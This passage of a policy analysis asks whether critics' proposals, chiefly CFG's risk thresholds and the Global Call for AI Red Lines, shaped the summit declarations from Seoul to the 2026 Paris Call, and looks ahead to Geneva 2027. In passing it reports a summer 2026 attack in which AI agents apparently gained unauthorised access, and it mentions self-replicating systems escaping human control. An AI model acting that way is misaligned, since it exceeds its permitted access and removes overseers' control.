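After the Seoul ministers said they planned to identify risk thresholds, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, tried to turn the plan into something that governments could adopt in Paris. In CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, the researcher Bengüsu Özcan asked them to do four things:

1. Agree that the world needs common thresholds for advanced AI.
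2. Set interim thresholds and improve them over time.
3. Agree on what terms such as "frontier AI", "deception" and "control" mean.
4. Commit to creating national regulators by the end of 2025.

The interim thresholds would combine the computing power used to train a model with what the model can do, such as help someone to synthesise a biological agent, copy itself, or improve its own code. As precedents for the computing threshold, CFG cited the figures of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in an American executive order, which President Trump revoked three weeks before the Paris summit.

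CFG also answered the objection that nobody yet knows how to write a good threshold. It argued that regulators in radiology and food safety have set provisional limits by expert consensus when they had little experimental data, then corrected them later, and that an imperfect limit protects people while the research continues.

The proposal seemed easy for governments to act on. It was specific, built on a plan that ministers had already endorsed, and quoted the French envoy's own wish to "move to concrete actions". But governments took up none of its four points in Paris, or in New Delhi a year later.

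Thresholds came back in September 2026, when leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that would convene governments once a model crossed one, but had gone again by November. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not say what the thresholds would be. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea and repeated it. The proposal resembles CFG's suggestion that work on thresholds might eventually pass to an international organisation. But the leaders used none of CFG's distinctive details, and several of their governments had endorsed the Seoul plan themselves, so the idea need not have come from CFG.

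On 30 November, three weeks after OpenAI signed the Paris Call, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for shared limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This weakens the excuse that companies would never have signed a text with thresholds in it. But publishing a memo is easier than signing a commitment, and nobody has said publicly whether the drafters of the Paris Call asked OpenAI if it would sign such a text.

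### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The red-lines campaign is the easiest of the four cases to judge because it set a deadline. CeSIA launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with ways to verify and enforce it.

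Génération-NT gives examples of what such an agreement might prohibit: letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, building fully autonomous weapons, creating systems that copy themselves without human control, and using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society wanted an independent global body "with real powers" to define and enforce the limits.

The campaign's central argument is that the Seoul company pledges are weak because each company sets its own thresholds. A company can set them too high and gain an advantage over more careful competitors. A prohibition that applied to everyone would remove that advantage.

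Seventy organisations supported the appeal at its launch, alongside its prominent individual backers. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Many of the people who judge summit declarations also signed, including Laura Caroli, Andrea Miotti, Nick Moës and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who all commented on the Paris statement. So did the heads of SaferAI, The Midas Project and PauseAI US. When several of these people call a declaration weak, their verdicts are less independent than they look.

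The organisers made the same kind of compromise that summit hosts make. They left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed otherwise, and they endorsed no particular red line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This attracted more signatories but gave friendly governments no specific wording to copy into a declaration.

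The campaign wanted a treaty with prohibitions, verification, and an independent body to oversee both. The later texts compare with that proposal as follows.

| Text | Prohibitions | Verification | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None | None |
| September call, 2026 | None | Leaders ask others to explore it | Leaders ask others to explore it |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Evaluation "where appropriate" | Signatories consider a "cooperation mechanism" |

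The September call comes closest, and its two organisers shared some of the campaign's worries. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, named biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems as his main concerns, and personally favoured a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown and distanced themselves from predictions of doom.

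Around the time of the Paris Call, President Macron told *Les Echos* that governments should prohibit uses of AI that put children at risk. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) calls this a "red line". It was the closest anyone in the French government came to the campaign's language, but none of it appears in the Paris Call, and risk to children was not among the campaign's main examples.

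At the beginning of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red line in these texts, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its end-of-year deadline. On 23 November Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework finished on that schedule would come about eleven months after the campaign's deadline and would not necessarily prohibit anything.

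Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has since called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. The campaigners could fairly claim that governments now discuss their subject much more than in 2025, but they can't yet point to a government that has agreed to ban anything at their request.

### What else could explain the shifts?

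Civil-society groups asked for firmer language on frontier safety before the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits and before the Paris Call. Governments weakened the language twice and then strengthened it. The groups' demand stayed much the same, so it can't by itself explain the change. There are four main candidates for what else happened between February and September 2026.

The host's interests explain the weaker texts well. France wanted to talk about investment and public interest AI in 2025, India wanted to talk about access in 2026, and both got the declaration they wanted. Those interests explain the Paris Call less well, because France was the convener again and Macron was still president. One French interest does fit, since a common evaluation framework and a public repository of findings would help a country that uses mostly American models. Macron told the UN General Assembly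 in September that countries must build "the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private actors, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He also told *Les Echos* that he would push for European regulation and try to get the Americans and Canadians to follow it.

American policy helps to explain what is missing from the autumn texts, especially the Paris Call, whose hosts had the American treasury secretary in the meeting. Trump told the same General Assembly that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and meant to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Stubb wanted the United States and China to join, and he left the form of his proposed institution open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. American policy does not explain why loss of control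 came back into the texts, since it had not become any friendlier to the subject. It may even have helped by accident, because once the United States was not going to sign, the others had less reason to word the texts to suit it.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the explanation that best fits the timing. InfoCom takes the September signatories' remark about AI systems gaining unauthorised access as a reference to the attack on Hugging Face. Some details of the Paris Call are also consistent with this explanation, such as its mention of "AI control incidents" and its extension of the shutdown promise to models not yet released.

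Company leaders have also called for limits themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his first appeal for oversight on 12 September, nine days before the September call, and Altman agreed within hours. The call's signatories cited warnings from technology executives as well as scientists. Such warnings make it easier for a prime minister to act, because nobody can say that the industry thinks the danger is imaginary. On 30 November Amodei went further, suggesting that Congress consider independent audits, a power for the government to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. If he is right, the companies would have reason to want governments to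 sign such limits whatever the critics said.

These causes probably worked together. The July attack gave governments a reason to return to the subject, the executives made it respectable, French interests favoured evaluation, and American opposition discouraged anything stronger. The September call might well have taken much the same form without the red-lines campaign, but it's hard to imagine that happening without the attack.

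Critics may still have played a part. Some of the scientists whose warnings governments cited are also campaigners, and some of the companies' employees signed the red-lines appeal, so criticism may have reached governments through the companies. Critics also kept using terms such as "loss of control" during two years when the declarations left them out. But governments had already used the same idea at Bletchley and Seoul, so they could have taken it from their own documents.

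The whistleblower clause in the Paris Call may have come from civil society. It is not an obvious response to an attack by AI agents, and companies had little reason to propose it. The head of The AI Whistleblower Initiative is among the red-lines signatories, but no public evidence connects his group with the drafting. Officials could also have taken the idea from California's law on frontier AI, which already protects whistleblowers. A researcher with access to the drafters should ask about this clause first.

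### Influence on things other than wording

A group can fail to change a declaration but still change something else that matters, so the table lists the two separately. The last column records changes toward what critics wanted, whether or not the critics caused them.

| Demand | Wording of later texts | Agenda, access and press |
|---|---|---|
| Restore frontier safety to the Paris draft | No change | Critics' objections were in the press before the summit opened |
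| Wider inclusion | General references from Paris onwards; possibly the energy observatory | Much larger attendance in Paris; four groups on one copy of the Paris Call |
| Risk thresholds | A passing reference in September 2026; nothing in the Paris Call | Altman and Brockman propose shared thresholds |
| Red lines | No prohibition in any text | A launch at the UN; Burnham proposes a pact on human control |

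The critics' effect is easiest to prove in press coverage, because journalists name their sources. Stanciuc's headline on the Paris Call covers both the companies' signatures and CeSIA's complaint.

The effect of press coverage is less clear. It could make officials more careful next time, or it could teach them to call a declaration something else. People who work on catastrophic risk harshly criticized the Paris statement, but the next summit, in New Delhi, produced a text with even less on the subject. This suggests that bad press alone does not make governments write stronger declarations.

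### Do harsh verdicts cost groups their access?

Some people who deal with governments worry about tone. If officials give access in return for useful information, a group that calls their work "negligence" or "platitudes" embarrasses them and gives them nothing they can use, so they will invite somebody else. Groups left outside will then know less about the next draft, and their criticism will again come too late, as it did in Paris.

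The record gives this argument some support, but not much. The AI Now Institute attended the Bletchley summit, criticised it, and was not on the list for Seoul. But Seoul had far fewer academic and civil-society bodies overall, so most of the less critical ones were absent too. SaferAI was on the Canadian list of signatories even though it had graded companies harshly and its leaders had supported the red-lines appeal. However, a host may tolerate criticism of companies more readily than criticism of its own declaration.

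Public verdicts also don't show whether a group softened its criticism to keep an invitation. If the worry about access is justified, looking only at those verdicts would miss much of its effect.

The best argument against softening criticism to keep access is that access has not changed declarations much. The people France consulted before the 2025 summit had about as much access as civil society has ever had to a declaration, and they got an energy observatory but no thresholds. CFG was courteous and precise, but achieved no more than critics who were blunt and vague. A group that gives up its freedom to call a text empty should expect something in return, and so far hosts have mostly offered a place in the discussions.

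A second reply is that groups can divide the work. If PauseAI demands a halt, a think tank that asks for one sentence on thresholds looks moderate, and an official may be relieved to talk to it. But a host that feels attacked may treat all its critics alike. Neither effect is visible in the summit texts, where governments conceded no more to the moderate request than to the radical one.

Whether an official can use the criticism probably matters more than its tone. If an official has two days to satisfy 27 member states, being told that the draft lacks substance doesn't help, but a replacement sentence might if it comes early enough.

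### What will happen in Geneva?

The Swiss summit of June 2027 is the next opportunity to see whether criticism changes what governments sign. Most of the outstanding demands were addressed to governments in general or to the summit series, but the Swiss have inherited them. CFG wanted the series to treat setting and revising risk thresholds as "a core, ongoing responsibility". The red-lines campaigners wanted an agreement that governments will not reach by the campaign's deadline. Rights groups' proposals from New Delhi for transparency duties and independent oversight are also outstanding.

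Switzerland has been clearest about participation. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of preparations, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at a UN meeting in July, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists civil society among the participants, alongside governments, international organisations, researchers and business. These statements indicate that civil society groups will attend, but not whether they will see a draft of the declaration.

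The government has also addressed funding before it could cause a scandal. It expects the summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and wants private companies to pay part of that. PCtipp reports that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't mention invitations or speaking slots. Critics who thought Big Tech dominated the Bletchley summit will want to see how the rule works in practice.

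Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that Switzerland, to save money, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. Campaigners may regret this because leaders attract media coverage, but the text need not be weaker without them. At Seoul, the leaders adopted a short, general declaration, while the ministers planned to identify thresholds.

Less is known about the substance of the 2027 Geneva summit. It has two themes, AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and the conditions for trustworthy and responsible AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will lead the preparations as the government's delegate, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Given her background, she might well be interested in shared methods of measurement. But the announced themes include neither thresholds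 nor red lines, and the government hopes for partnerships, projects and joint road maps. If the summit produced only those, assessors would have no new declaration to compare with the old ones.

If the 2027 summit produces a declaration, the Paris timetable suggests when its wording will settle. The EU authorised its negotiators ten weeks before the Paris summit, and national officials in Brussels saw a draft four weeks before it. At the same intervals, the EU would start negotiating in mid-April and officials would see a draft in late May. A group that wants the Seoul sentence on thresholds back should therefore send the Swiss its proposed wording by about March and publish it with a date, so that anyone can compare it with the final text and see that the request came first.
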